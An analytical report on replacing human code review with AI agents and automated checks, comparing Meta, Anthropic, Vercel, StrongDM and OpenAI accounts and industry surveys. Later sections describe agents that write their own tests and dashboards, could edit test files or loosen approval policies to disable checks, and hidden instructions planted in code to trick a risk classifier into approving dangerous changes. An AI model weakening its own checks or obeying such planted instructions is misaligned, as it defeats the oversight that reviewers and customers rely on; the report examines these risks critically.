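Meta has also tested a system for code that developers write with AI agents. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik et al., July 2026) describes ARCTIC, which helps an author check a change before merging it without prior peer review. The author remains involved, so a human may still read the code.

ARCTIC gives the author three kinds of information. The first is the author's intent, as inferred from the conversation with the agent and related documents. The second is a drift score. To produce it, a language model describes what the code does without seeing the conversation, and ARCTIC compares that description with the inferred intent on a scale from 0, for a close match, to 100. The third comes from a separate tool called Spotlight, which points out the parts of the code that most need attention.

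Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a time limit to calls to an outside service, but the agent also changes how the program handles failed payments. The drift score should rise because nobody asked for the second change. If drift is low and Spotlight finds nothing, the author can attest that the code is correct and merge it. Otherwise, ARCTIC shows the author the problem before sending the change to reviewers. Some self-approved changes are still peer reviewed after merging.

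Meta introduced the system in spring 2026 to engineering teams that opted in. By late spring, 78 authors a week were completing the self-review. They did so for 37% of eligible changes, and 76% of the changes they attested to merged through the faster path.

Maddila and colleagues monitored defects and reverts as guardrail metrics. They report no defects attributed to self-reviewed changes, but 0.33% of these changes were later reverted, nearly double the 0.17% for standard changes. They describe the higher rate as "within acceptable bounds for an early-access system", but at least some of those reverts probably reflect problems that were not counted as defects.

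The paper doesn't give the number of self-reviewed changes, so we can't be very confident in interpreting either result. A revert rate of 0.33% could mean one revert in 300 changes, which might easily be chance, or 50 in 15,000, which would be more worrying. Distinguishing the two rates reliably takes about 15,600 changes in each group, by the formula used for canaries. Finding no defects is also unremarkable in a small sample. If the true rate were 0.17%, 1,000 changes would have an 18% chance of showing none.

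The comparison also has selection problems. Code authors chose to take part, and the system sent suspicious changes to reviewers, so the self-reviewed group could be safer for either reason. But that group consists of AI-generated code, while the standard group may include many simple changes that are rarely reverted. The self-reviewed group's higher revert rate could therefore be due to the kind of code rather than the lack of peer review.

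Participants who used the new interface, which showed drift scores, reduced drift between versions by 5.76 points more than those who didn't. The difference was only marginally significant under a second statistical test. Participants also chose whether to use the new interface, so more careful authors may have been more likely to use it.

Maddila and colleagues' offline tests give a reason to be careful about relying on AI review. They collected 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem. Meta's existing AI reviewer flagged 24% of them, and Spotlight flagged 58%. At least one of Spotlight's top five comments identified the location of the defect in about 10% of cases, compared with 3% for the existing reviewer. RADAR also uses the existing reviewer as part of its own, but with stricter rules and on safer changes, so its miss rate there could be quite different.

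The tests also suggest that human review finds more faults than the older Microsoft study implied. Of the human comments that led authors to change their code, 44% were about correctness and 19% were about security. The Microsoft sample included comments that led to no change, which may explain part of the difference. Only 2% of comments from Meta's existing AI reviewer were about security.

### A trial that would settle the question

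Meta has already run a randomised experiment on code review. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, studied 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. They used each change's ID number to assign it either to normal review or to a process with an extra recommended reviewer and a warning before merging. A change's author could clear the warning by getting an expert's approval or by adding a plan for safe rollback, such as putting the change behind a feature flag.

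The extra process led authors to abandon 13% more changes and produced an almost 10% increase in the share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold. It added only 0.45% to the time from publication to merging. These results suggest that reviewers affected what authors did, but Paraspatki and colleagues measured only comments, abandoned changes and predicted risk, not whether the extra review prevented incidents.

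To measure the effect of removing human review, Meta could randomly send half of the changes RADAR approves to a human reviewer. Both groups would then go through the same tests, canaries and monitoring. The difference in incidents between the groups would be an estimate of how much human review adds to those protections.

Such a trial would need about 1.4 million changes in each group to detect the effect of human review, assuming RADAR's changes cause incidents 0.0034% of the time and review would prevent half of them. That is at least six months of approvals at RADAR's peak rate, and people would have to read 1.4 million mostly trivial changes.

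Meta could learn more, and sooner, by testing the removal of review for changes just above its current risk threshold, since it still has to decide whether to keep reviewing those. In Abreu and colleagues' data, changes between the 50th and 90th percentiles of risk caused incidents about 0.2% of the time. If removing review doubled that rate, a trial with 12,000 changes in each group would probably detect the increase. It would also cause about 24 additional incidents, so Meta should first exclude changes that could do permanent damage.

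Investigators should not know which group a change belongs to when they decide what caused an incident. They should record how much harm each incident did and how long recovery took. They should also keep checking for several months so that latent faults have time to appear.

Assigning individual changes to review or automatic approval after their authors have finished them would still not measure the extra care people take when they expect a reviewer. To measure that, Meta would have to assign whole teams and tell them beforehand whether colleagues would review their low-risk changes. This trial would need to be larger because changes from the same team tend to be similar, but it could also test whether teams that stop reading each other's code take longer to fix it.

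## Company reports: Anthropic, Vercel, StrongDM and OpenAI

Until somebody runs such a trial, most of the evidence from outside Meta comes from companies describing their own work. Four of them published detailed accounts in 2026, and all four have something to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the coding agents their posts describe. Vercel, which hosts websites, sells the AI tools it used in its experiment. StrongDM sells software that controls access to company systems, and its AI team promotes its own tools for building software with agents. Companies are also less likely to write about experiments that went badly.

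All four companies rely on automated checks before the merge, so none replaced human review with monitoring and rollback alone. They differ in how much they depend on recovery after the merge.

| Company and software | Main protection before merging | Recovery afterwards | Published results on failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: Claude Code, a coding agent | Tests, AI review and up to two human approvals | Flags, gradual release and fast rollback | Change in the share of reverts |
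| Vercel: website, sign-up pages and dashboards | A language model sorts changes by risk, and people review the risky ones | Rollback of deployments | Reverts, rollbacks and one incident |
| StrongDM: access-management software | Hidden scenarios, run against copies of outside services | None described | None |
| OpenAI: a product in internal testing | AI review, and tests on an isolated copy | Quick follow-up corrections | None |

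### Anthropic's layers

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes with two colleagues how the team checks it. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and without any rise in reverts or incidents. A typical change goes through seven steps:

1. Claude runs the tests and the build before opening a pull request, and a second agent reads the edits with no memory of how the first one wrote them.
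2. Automated tests run on several platforms, and any failure blocks the merge.
3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate review looks for security problems. Open findings from either review block the merge.
4. A classifier judges the risk and decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve the change.
5. The tests run again on the latest version of the codebase with the change added.
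6. The change goes out behind a feature flag, first to Anthropic's employees, then to customers who use the newest version, and last to those on the stable version.
7. The author and the engineer on call watch for trouble. They can switch off the flag, revert the change or fix forward.

Five of these steps come before the merge, so Anthropic relies heavily on prevention even though it has also invested in fast rollback.

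In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends three kinds of test for the first step. An end-to-end test uses the whole program as a customer would. A property test checks that a general rule holds for many inputs, and a differential test runs two versions of the program on the same inputs and compares the results. At the online shop, a differential test on last month's orders would show that the new delivery function undercharges rural customers.

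Anthropic's employees act as a canary in the sixth step. According to Willison, the team releases only features that employees keep using. But employees are unusually skilled users and may never encounter a fault that would confuse a beginner. In *Engineering at AI Speed*, a talk about building Claude Code, Wolff also stresses "unshipping", or quickly withdrawing a feature that turns out badly.

### What the revert figures can show

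From June to September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Customers are affected by the number of faults rather than the share, and the number of reverts could have risen or fallen, since both figures are minimums. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

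Other things changed besides the review process. Anthropic released six new models between 9 June and 1 September, according to the release dates in Willison's blog post about the company's source control. Better models may have written fewer bugs, regardless of who reviewed the code. The changes may also have become simpler. Willison reports that Claude Tag, an assistant that employees use through Slack, now merges 65% of the Claude Code team's product engineering pull requests. One recent example corrected confusing documentation, a change that is unlikely to need reverting.

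The revert rate also leaves out faults that the team fixes with a new change instead of a revert, or never traces to a particular change. Claude Code had quality failures in April 2026, shortly before the period these figures cover.

Anthropic (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, reports a much larger figure for a different codebase. Its main repository went from about 2,500 merged changes a day in May to over 30,000 in September, the two volumes compared in the tables above. However, Willison (2026), under the same title, describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. The 30,000 figure may therefore describe the busiest days better than the average one. With one-hour recovery and the 0.1% failure rate assumed earlier, 17,000 changes a day would mean 0.7 open incidents on average, instead of 1.25.

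Anthropic tests heavily before merging. Its automated tests make about 25 million copies of this codebase a day, which is more than 800 for every merged change even at the peak. The fall in reverts covers only Claude Code, which has its own repository, so it doesn't show that the main repository stayed safe as its volume grew twelvefold.

### When every reviewer is the same model

paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, points out that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude, which also writes most of the code. The agents that look for bugs, those that vote on the findings and those that check security could therefore all miss the same fault.

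Suppose one reviewer misses 30% of faults. Five reviewers who miss faults independently would all miss a given fault about 0.2% of the time. Suppose instead that the reviewers are copies of one model, each still missing 30% of faults, and that one fault in ten lies in a blind spot they all share. Five copies together would then miss just over 10% of faults, and adding more copies would hardly help.

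paddo has some evidence that models do repeat their mistakes. When paddo replayed real changes from a working codebase, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. An OpenAI model had a blind spot of its own, leaving out the same instruction in all four of its runs.

In daily work, paddo has a model from another company review changes after Claude. Over five weeks, 51 of these reviews covered a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then accepted as real, and in 29 it found a serious one. Canary metrics could easily miss some of these bugs, including a refund that the system counted twice and a file path that let one user read another's files.

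These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large change accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews that found them. Some of the code was also added after Claude's review. Paddo reports no comparison with a second review by Claude, so we cannot tell from the counts how much of the benefit came from using a different model and how much from reviewing the code twice. Even on this evidence, a review by another model seems worth adding because it is cheap. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong, so someone or something has to check them.

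Anthropic has a partial remedy for blind spots in its AI reviewer. According to paddo's summary, the team turns every past incident into a test for the reviewer and rejects any change to the reviewer that doesn't improve its score. This can correct a blind spot only after it has caused an incident that somebody noticed.

The team also had to limit its agents' reviews after one pull request went through more than 50 rounds overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. Without a limit, reviews could continue endlessly, because each repair can introduce a new problem for the next round to find.

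Another criticism is that people may not understand the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in their head. This is probably true of most large software, including software written by hand. The greater risk is that nobody understands a particular part. An engineer can roll back a release without understanding it, but would need to understand the code to repair a fault that has gone unnoticed for months.

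### Vercel: sorting changes into two classes

Vercel reported in April 2026 that one of its largest codebases receives over 400 pull requests a week. Until the experiment, a person had to approve each one, and the average wait before merging was 29 hours. Yet over half of the approvals came without a comment, and reviewers gave 18% of them in under five minutes.

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a classifier, built on Google's Gemini, that reads every change and puts it in one of two classes:

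| Class | Kinds of change | Who approves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High risk | Logins, payments, data integrity, security, infrastructure, and anything that touches 100 or more files | A person |
| Low risk | Page design, tests, documentation, reorganised code, and features behind a switched-off flag | Vercel's agent |

Some files also have designated owners, and a person must approve any change to them. The classifier must quote the relevant edits before rating a change, which makes it harder for a misleading title to affect the result. Vercel tuned the classifier to overestimate risk, but it also chooses low risk when it finds no evidence of danger, which has the opposite effect. It rated 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk. The remaining 7–8% could skip human review unless one of the fixed rules caught them.

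Test changes and code behind a switched-off flag may not belong in the low-risk class. An agent could weaken a test without a person seeing it. Code behind a switched-off flag is harmless until somebody turns the flag on, and that step may never go through the classifier.

Vercel tried the classifier in three phases. The classifier first rated changes without affecting them, then showed engineers its ratings and reasons, and finally approved low-risk changes itself. The company would have ended the experiment if reverts or rollbacks had exceeded three times their normal rate, or if engineers had turned against it. These limits were loose, since reverts could have risen from about seven a week to 20 before the experiment stopped.

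671 low-risk changes merged without human review, and the team reverted none of them. Engineers could still ask for a review, and the team reverted two (0.39%) of the 513 low-risk changes that got one. This comparison is fairer than Meta's because both groups come from the same risk class. But engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, and they may have chosen the ones they were unsure about.

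The sample is also small. If 0.39% of unreviewed changes needed reverting, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no reverts in 671 changes. Vercel's own calculation allows a true rate of up to 0.6%. The experiment makes it unlikely that dropping review was disastrous for these changes, but it can't show that review made no difference.

By these counts, 57% of low-risk changes skipped review, so the share of all changes that skipped review in that period must have been lower. The headline figure of 58% probably comes from another period or covers only low-risk changes.

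Rollbacks across the whole codebase fell from 2.8 a week to 1.9. That count avoids the selection problem, but if each period lasted ten weeks, the totals would be 28 and 19, a difference that chance could easily produce. Only one rollback during the experiment involved a fault that had caused an incident. The classifier had rated that change high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it.

The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9 hours. Reviewers had fewer changes to read, and large, risky ones waited nine hours for a first review instead of nearly 25. Reviewers also raised security concerns more often, in 27.2% of reviews compared with 6.3% before. The extra time and the classifier's note explaining why each change was risky may have helped them.

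Dropping review also changed when people released code. The busiest time for merging moved from the afternoon to between 6 and 10 pm, and more changes merged at weekends. Amazon bans deployments at these times because fewer engineers are available to respond. Waiting for a reviewer had kept more of Vercel's releases within working hours, so a company that drops review may need a rule about release times or more engineers on call.

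### StrongDM: testing against simulated services

StrongDM's AI team goes furthest in removing people from work on the code, and relies on the hidden scenarios described earlier. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) compares these scenarios to the held-back data that researchers use to check whether a model has memorised its training examples.

A scenario for access-management software might require that a new employee can open the finance team's spreadsheet and loses that access when they leave the company. Agents play the users and run through each scenario many times. A language model judges every run, and the team defines satisfaction as the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user.

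McCarthy prefers this score to a simple pass or fail because much of the team's software itself contains AI agents, which may behave differently each time they run. However, an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose the team runs 200 scenarios 50 times each, and the only one that fails is a check that former employees lose their access, which fails every time. Satisfaction would be 99.5%, although this fault could matter more to a customer than everything else the software does. The team could avoid this by requiring certain scenarios to succeed every time.

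The scenarios run against the "Digital Twin Universe", a set of working imitations of Okta (a login service), Jira, Slack and three Google products. The team can use them to run thousands of scenarios an hour and simulate failures that would be dangerous on the real services. Willison, who saw a demonstration, says that agents built each imitation from the service's public documentation. The target was full compatibility with the client libraries that programs use to connect to the real service.

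An imitation built this way is only as accurate as the documentation and the libraries. If Slack changes, or behaves in a way that neither covers, a scenario can succeed against the copy and fail for a customer. Production telemetry would reveal the difference, but McCarthy describes no production monitoring, canary release or rollback, and the published case for StrongDM's approach relies entirely on testing before release.

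Testing does have an advantage for this product, because a scenario can check that a former employee has lost access, whereas a canary would probably record that person's successful login as a sign of health. But testing only catches this fault if someone has thought of the scenario. McCarthy's post gives no figures for faults, incidents or recovery times, so it describes the method but offers little evidence that it works.

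The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill by. Willison puts this at $20,000 a month and finds the approach much less interesting if it costs that much. At many companies, the same money would pay for a good deal of human review.

### OpenAI: light gates and searchable telemetry

Starting in late August 2025, three engineers at OpenAI, later seven, built a product without writing any code by hand. They directed the company's Codex agent, which wrote about a million lines and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that hundreds of employees have used the product and that a few people outside the company are testing it.

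People may review changes but don't have to. Codex reviews its own edits, asks other agents to review them, and responds to their feedback until they all approve. It often merges the change itself. Lopopolo writes that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive," so few checks can block a merge, and when a test fails only some of the time, the team often deals with it afterwards instead of holding up the work.

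In the loss formula, this means the damage from a failure is small and easy to undo, which may well be true of an internal test version. Lopopolo justifies the approach by the agents' high output and adds that it would be irresponsible in a team with few changes. But a large number of changes doesn't make any of them easier to reverse, so a payment system that merged 1,500 changes in a week would still need strict checks.

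The post's most useful idea is using telemetry to test changes before merging them. Each change gets its own copy of the application, with logs, metrics and traces that Codex can search, and OpenAI deletes the copy when the task ends. An engineer can ask for a service that starts in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex can measure the start-up time, edit the code and measure again. The copy has no real customers, so it can't show how people use the product or how it behaves under their combined load.

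Codex also writes the tests, the release tools and the definitions of the production dashboards. This conflicts with the principle of keeping measurements out of the agents' control. Lopopolo describes separate programs that enforce several fixed rules about the code's structure, but Codex wrote those programs too.

Code quality declined in ways that production monitoring would probably not have detected. Codex copied patterns it found in the codebase, including bad ones, and engineers at one point spent every Friday cleaning up the bad code. Background agents now look for such code and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how coherent a codebase like this will remain over several years.

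*Harness Engineering*, a commentary on software author Martin Fowler's website, argues that such a system should direct people's attention to where it matters most, and need not try to eliminate it. OpenAI's post gives no figures for reverts, incidents or recovery times, so it shows that agents can build a working product this way but not how often that product fails.

### Which changes still need a person

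Anthropic always requires a person to approve changes to billing, the automatic updater and the files that control its tests, according to paddo. This list is sensible because a billing fault can take customers' money, a broken updater could prevent repairs from reaching the copies of Claude Code on customers' computers, and an agent that could edit the test files could disable the other checks. Willison also reports that people still review critical changes, while the team relies more on automated review for the product's "outer layers".

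Vercel requires human review in similar areas, and its agent never approves changes from first-time contributors. StrongDM's rule allows no exceptions, even though its product handles access to other systems, which would put much of its code in Vercel's high-risk class. OpenAI's team doesn't reserve any kind of change for human review, but failures in the product it is working on would affect relatively few people.

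Anthropic's position on automated approval changed during 2026. In March, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* told customers that its review tool would not approve changes because that was "still a human call". In November, Anthropic launched a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that can review, fix and approve changes under a policy the customer writes. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic advises most customers to start by only observing what the policy would decide. Anthropic cites the fall in the Claude Code team's reverts in support of the product.

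Anthropic gives customers more cautious advice in its training lesson *AI in the PR review loop*, which tells them to require approval from a person or team that owns the code.

### Who answers for a failure

The Claude Code team's principle is "You land it, you own it", which makes whoever merges a change responsible for it. Responsibility is clear when an engineer merges the change, but less clear when Claude Tag does. The documentation fix mentioned earlier began when a product manager asked about a customer's confusion. Making the person who asked responsible would give each change a human owner, but that person may be unable to judge or repair the code.

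Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* discusses whether the engineers who designed StrongDM's process, the company that supplied the model or the company that sold the product would be liable for a security failure. The article argues that existing legal frameworks assume somebody looked at the work. It finds no standard for an adequate satisfaction score and no established method for auditing software that agents have tested against copies. Software contracts still contain the same disclaimers as when people reviewed the code, so a customer may bear much of the loss without knowing how the vendor made the product.

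Many auditors also look for separation of duties, where one person can't both write a change and approve it alone, to prevent fraud as well as mistakes. Vercel argues that its system still meets SOC 2, a widely used audit standard for companies that handle customers' data. It interprets such standards as requiring a company to authorise, document, test and approve changes consistently, but not to have a colleague read each one. Vercel worked on the system with its head of compliance. Every change now has a written risk assessment, whereas 52% of the earlier approvals had no documentation.

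Better records help an auditor, but they don't provide a second person's judgement. Other rules may be stricter than Vercel's reading of SOC 2, and Meta excludes code that falls under US financial-reporting law from its automatic approval.

A company can also lose separate approval without intending to. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the documentation for one of the Claude Ship agents, lists several ways this can happen:

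- If the policy requires one person, the author can count as that person.
- If it requires nobody, a change that an agent wrote can merge without any person looking at it.
- If GitHub requires one approval, Claude's approval can satisfy the rule.
- If the policy lets Claude approve but doesn't require a review first, Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

An auditor who only counted approvals would count Claude's approval in the third case as a second party's, even if Claude had also written the change. According to paddo, the Claude Code team never counts an agent's approval as a person's in its own process.

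Whoever controls the approval policy can let their own changes through. Claude Approvals checks each change against the policy already in the codebase, so a change that loosens the policy must still pass the old version, but later changes can benefit from the looser one. To make this harder, Anthropic's command for sending a change through this process doesn't commit edits to the folder that holds the policy (Osmani, 2026, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*). Someone can still commit them by hand, so the policy file needs a separate approver.

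An outsider might instead try to deceive the classifier with instructions hidden in the code. Vercel removes invisible characters, tests its system against three such attacks and gives the model no tools beyond returning a rating. Vercel says that, at worst, a successful attack would get one low-risk change approved automatically. But an attacker would want the classifier to label a dangerous change as low risk, and that change could then merge without review unless a fixed rule caught it. To keep separate approval meaningful, a company would have to record whether a person or an agent gave each approval, and require a second person to approve changes that could hide theft or open the system to intruders.

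## Surveys and cross-company data: change failures and recovery times

Surveys and data pooled from hundreds of companies should give a better idea of what usually happens than accounts a few companies choose to publish. The largest survey programme, Google's DORA, has questioned more than 39,000 people since 2014, according to the blog post *safe at any speed*.

### DORA's measures and its findings on approval

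For years, DORA used four measures of software delivery: how often a team deploys, how long a change takes to reach production, the change failure rate, and how long the team takes to recover from a failed deployment. In 2024 it added the rework rate, which is the share of deployments that are unplanned and made to fix a bug affecting users. In *DORA 2025*, DORA's lead, Harvey (2025), describes the change from four measures to five as official.

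The rework rate can include faults that monitoring misses. The online shop's postcode crash needs an urgent repair, so it counts as a change failure. If an accountant discovers the undercharged deliveries a month later, the shop may not treat them as urgent, but the deployment that fixes the fault counts as rework.

In 2024, DORA also moved recovery time from its stability measures, where it had been grouped with the change failure rate, to its throughput measures. In the survey answers, recovery time varied with deployment speed, presumably because a team that can release quickly can also release a repair quickly. DORA now measures instability by failures and rework.

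In *Accelerate*, a 2018 book about the first four years of DORA's surveys, Forsgren, Humble and Kim report that teams needing approval from an outside manager or a change advisory board (a committee that approves releases) deployed less often and recovered more slowly than others. Their change failure rate was no better. In DORA's 2019 survey, organisations with heavy approval procedures were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

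These findings concern approval by people outside the team. Teams that used peer review and teams with no approval process both performed well, so the surveys support dropping approval committees but not peer review. Organisations may also set up committees because their changes keep failing, which would hide any benefit the committees bring.

The 2019 survey also found that the best teams deployed 208 times as often as the worst and had one seventh the change failure rate, a popular comparison that *safe at any speed* repeats. DORA had sorted teams into these groups by the same measures, so some of the difference comes from the sorting.

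### AI use in the 2025 survey

*DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals and over 100 hours of qualitative data. People who used AI more reported higher throughput, but also more instability. DORA concludes that AI is an amplifier, helping organisations that already work well and worsening the problems of struggling ones.

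A year earlier, DORA had linked AI use to slightly lower throughput as well as lower stability. The two years are hard to compare because DORA changed its method. Harvey told TechTarget that the 2025 results are in standard deviations, which express a shift in an outcome relative to the usual spread of answers. Converting such a result into a number of extra failed deployments requires knowing that spread.

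Higher instability in this survey means more failures and rework, not slower recovery. The throughput score could rise even if recovery got slower, provided teams deployed much more often. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how AI affects recovery. It also relies on people's estimates of their own team's performance, and teams that use more AI may differ in other ways.

DORA does not appear to have published a 2026 edition of its annual survey. Harvey's 2026 talk, *AI is an Amplifier*, still presents the 2025 findings.

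### Faros: records from 4,000 teams

Faros uses companies' own records instead of opinions. Its first 2026 report, *The Acceleration Whiplash*, covers two years of data from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters of lowest AI use with the two of highest use. It published a measure only if at least six companies had data for it and its correlation with AI use was statistically significant. Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) gives newer figures, from the latest 12 months.

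| Change from low to high AI use | First report, April | Update, September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% | +14.5% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% | +125.4% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% | +43.9% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% | +76.3% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% | +71.8% |
| Mean time to remediate an incident | Not reported | +25.8% |

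The 242.7% figure is hard to reconcile with the others. In the first report, monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and each developer merged 16.2% more pull requests. If teams stayed the same size, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36%. The measures may cover different companies, or Faros may have averaged the teams' percentage changes, which would let a few teams with low starting rates dominate the average. For example, if three teams stay level and a fourth goes from one incident per 1,000 pull requests to ten, the average rise is 225%. Faros excluded outliers but doesn't explain how it identified them.

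Faros also interprets the ratio as the probability that a pull request causes an incident. Ardan Labs' *AI-Generated Code Quality* (2026) points out that this doesn't follow, because Faros did not trace each incident to a change. A supplier outage adds an incident even if every pull request was sound. Periods of high AI use also mostly came after periods of low use, so anything else that changed over those two years could have contributed.

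The 242.7% and 14.5% figures have different starting points, so the fall from one to the other may not show a large improvement or support Faros's suggestion that quality per change has stabilised. Twelve months contain only four quarters, so if Faros kept its method, the update compared one half of the past year with the other. AI use was probably already high in both halves. If incidents per pull request had tripled before that year began and then risen by another 14.5%, the update would show only the later rise.

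The increases in unreviewed merges are also relative, and Faros doesn't give the starting share. If one pull request in ten skipped review before, a 31.3% rise would take that share to about 13%. Faros counts a pull request as reviewed even if only an AI agent reviewed it, and agents were reviewing 25% of pull requests by the first report. The number of changes that no person read may therefore have grown faster than these figures show.

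*The State of Code Review 2026*, published by Reviewsaur, which sells a code-review tool, examined 77,949 merged pull requests and found that one in three of those in team repositories had no approval from anyone. Of the approvals people gave, 62% had no comment, and 509 came too fast for anyone to have read the code. An approval on record is therefore weak evidence that somebody read the change.

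In the first Faros report, agents that started work without a person opened fewer than 1% of pull requests, so the data mostly describe developers using AI tools. Faros's warning that removing people would make matters much worse is therefore a prediction. Faros also has a commercial interest, because it sells software for tracking AI coding costs and results, choosing models and giving agents better context. It recommends fixing quality when agents write the code instead of adding reviewers.

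### DX: failure rates that vary more

DX sells a platform for measuring developers' productivity. Its *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) covers more than 500 organisations that use the platform, with data mainly from April to June 2026. It compares companies' change failure rates with an industry benchmark of 4%.

Reock, who wrote the report, found that the change failure rate had become more volatile, with swings of up to three percentage points in either direction. The rate at a company that started at the benchmark could therefore rise to 7% or fall to 1%. According to the summary, "many organizations" had such swings, but the main text calls them outliers. DX publishes no average change, so the results don't show whether failures became more common overall.

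Some of this volatility could be chance. If a team deploys 100 times a quarter with a constant true failure rate of 4%, its measured rate will move by at least three points between consecutive quarters more than a third of the time. With 1,000 deployments a quarter, a move that large would happen less than once in 1,000 comparisons. Most groups in DX's data had increased their deployment frequency, which should have reduced chance variation, so the added volatility may be real. Reock believes AI has amplified an existing pattern, but notes that over 90% of developers now use AI, which leaves no proper comparison group.

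The result also depends on what each company counts as a failure. If each of Stripe's automatic rollbacks counts as a failed change, its failure rate is 18%, more than four times the benchmark, even though the service is highly reliable. A company that misses most of its faults would have a lower rate.

DX also found a trend toward longer recovery from failed deployments, but gives no figure. In the same period, developers reported that debugging in production had become slightly easier and that code was easier to understand, but their confidence that they could change it without breaking something fell by 6.1%. Reock suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that faults in AI-written code may be harder to trace when the developer who merged it didn't fully understand it.

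### What engineering leaders report

Several companies that sell tools for finding or preventing faults commissioned surveys in 2026. One was New Relic, which sells software for observability, the ability to understand a running system from its telemetry. *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) surveyed 200 technology leaders about AI-generated code. Some 78% said that incidents had increased, and 96% considered observability imperative for managing such code.

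Incidents may have risen simply because companies released more changes. According to Faros's account of the survey, 94% of the leaders rated AI-generated code above human code at the point of review. This could mean that faults in AI-generated code are hard to see by reading it, but the leaders may also know little about the code their teams review.

According to IT Brief UK, nearly 62% of leaders said their teams often trust AI-generated code enough to release it without checking every line by hand. This figure doesn't measure how many teams or changes skip a line-by-line check, and a reviewer who doesn't check every line may still read most of a change.

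The debugging company Undo commissioned the research firm Coleman Parkes to survey 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies with complex, critical software. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published by LeadDev, reports that 81% said their company had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers the same survey, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

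A low failure rate could produce the 81% figure. At one failure per 1,000 changes, a company that merges 1,660 AI-assisted changes in six months, or about 13 each working day, has an 81% chance of at least one failure. Large companies merge far more than that. A low failure rate could also produce the headline figure in Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026), another vendor's survey of 500 people in the US.

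Undo's results on how well engineers understand AI-generated code are more useful. Leaders estimated that 35% of this code reaches production before their engineers fully understand it, and 93% said an AI hallucination had led somebody to misdiagnose a fault. Both problems could slow recovery, although the published figures don't show by how much. Undo has a commercial interest in these results because it sells help with both problems.

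Another vendor, Lightrun, polled 200 reliability and operations leaders about repairs. Knowles (2026), in *AI code still needs production debugging, report finds*, reports that 88% of their companies need two or three manual redeployments to confirm that an AI-generated fix works. If each redeployment needed a 40-minute canary, confirming the fix would take 80 to 120 minutes.

### What the data can and cannot separate

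Debates about these sources often mix up whether AI-written changes fail more often, whether unreviewed changes fail more often, and whether recovery has become slower. The sources address different parts of this:

| Source | Failures of AI-written changes | Failures of unreviewed changes | Recovery time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DORA | People who use more AI report more failures and rework | No comparison | Combined with other measures of throughput |
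| Faros | More incidents and bugs per pull request when teams use more AI | Counts unreviewed merges but doesn't link them to incidents | Mean time to remediate up 25.8% |
| DX | More volatile failure rates, with no average given | No comparison | Tending to lengthen, with no figure |
| New Relic | More incidents at most companies | No comparison | No measurement |
| Undo | At least one AI-linked incident at most companies | No comparison | Reports misdiagnoses, but no recovery times |

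Even the evidence on AI-written changes is indirect, because it compares people, teams or periods with more and less AI use. If reviewers were so busy with agents' code that they missed faults in changes written by people, incidents would rise with AI use even if the AI-written changes never failed.

None of these surveys or datasets links whether an individual change was reviewed to whether it later failed. Faros found that incidents and unreviewed merges rose together, but the unreviewed changes might be the harmless ones. Meta and Vercel each compared reviewed and unreviewed changes, but only within a single company and with the selection problems described earlier.

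The evidence for slower recovery is also limited. Pooling thousands of teams reduces the random variation that makes MTTR unreliable for one company, but it doesn't show why the average rose. Suppose a company has eight 30-minute incidents and two five-hour ones each month, for a mean of 84 minutes. If better canaries prevent four of the short ones, the mean rises to 120 minutes, even though no incident takes longer than before.

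The total workload appears to have grown in any case. With 125.4% more incidents that each take 25.8% longer, Little's law implies that a typical team would have about 2.8 times as many open on average. This assumes that both increases apply to the same teams.

*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that teams were repairing broken main branches, the shared versions of their codebases, sooner than before. The newsletter comes from CircleCI, which sells automated building and testing, and draws on 22 million automated workflows from August 2026. This finding appears to contradict the evidence on recovery, but both trends could be true because a broken main branch mostly delays developers, while a failure in production affects customers.

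### Why Meta and Anthropic report better results

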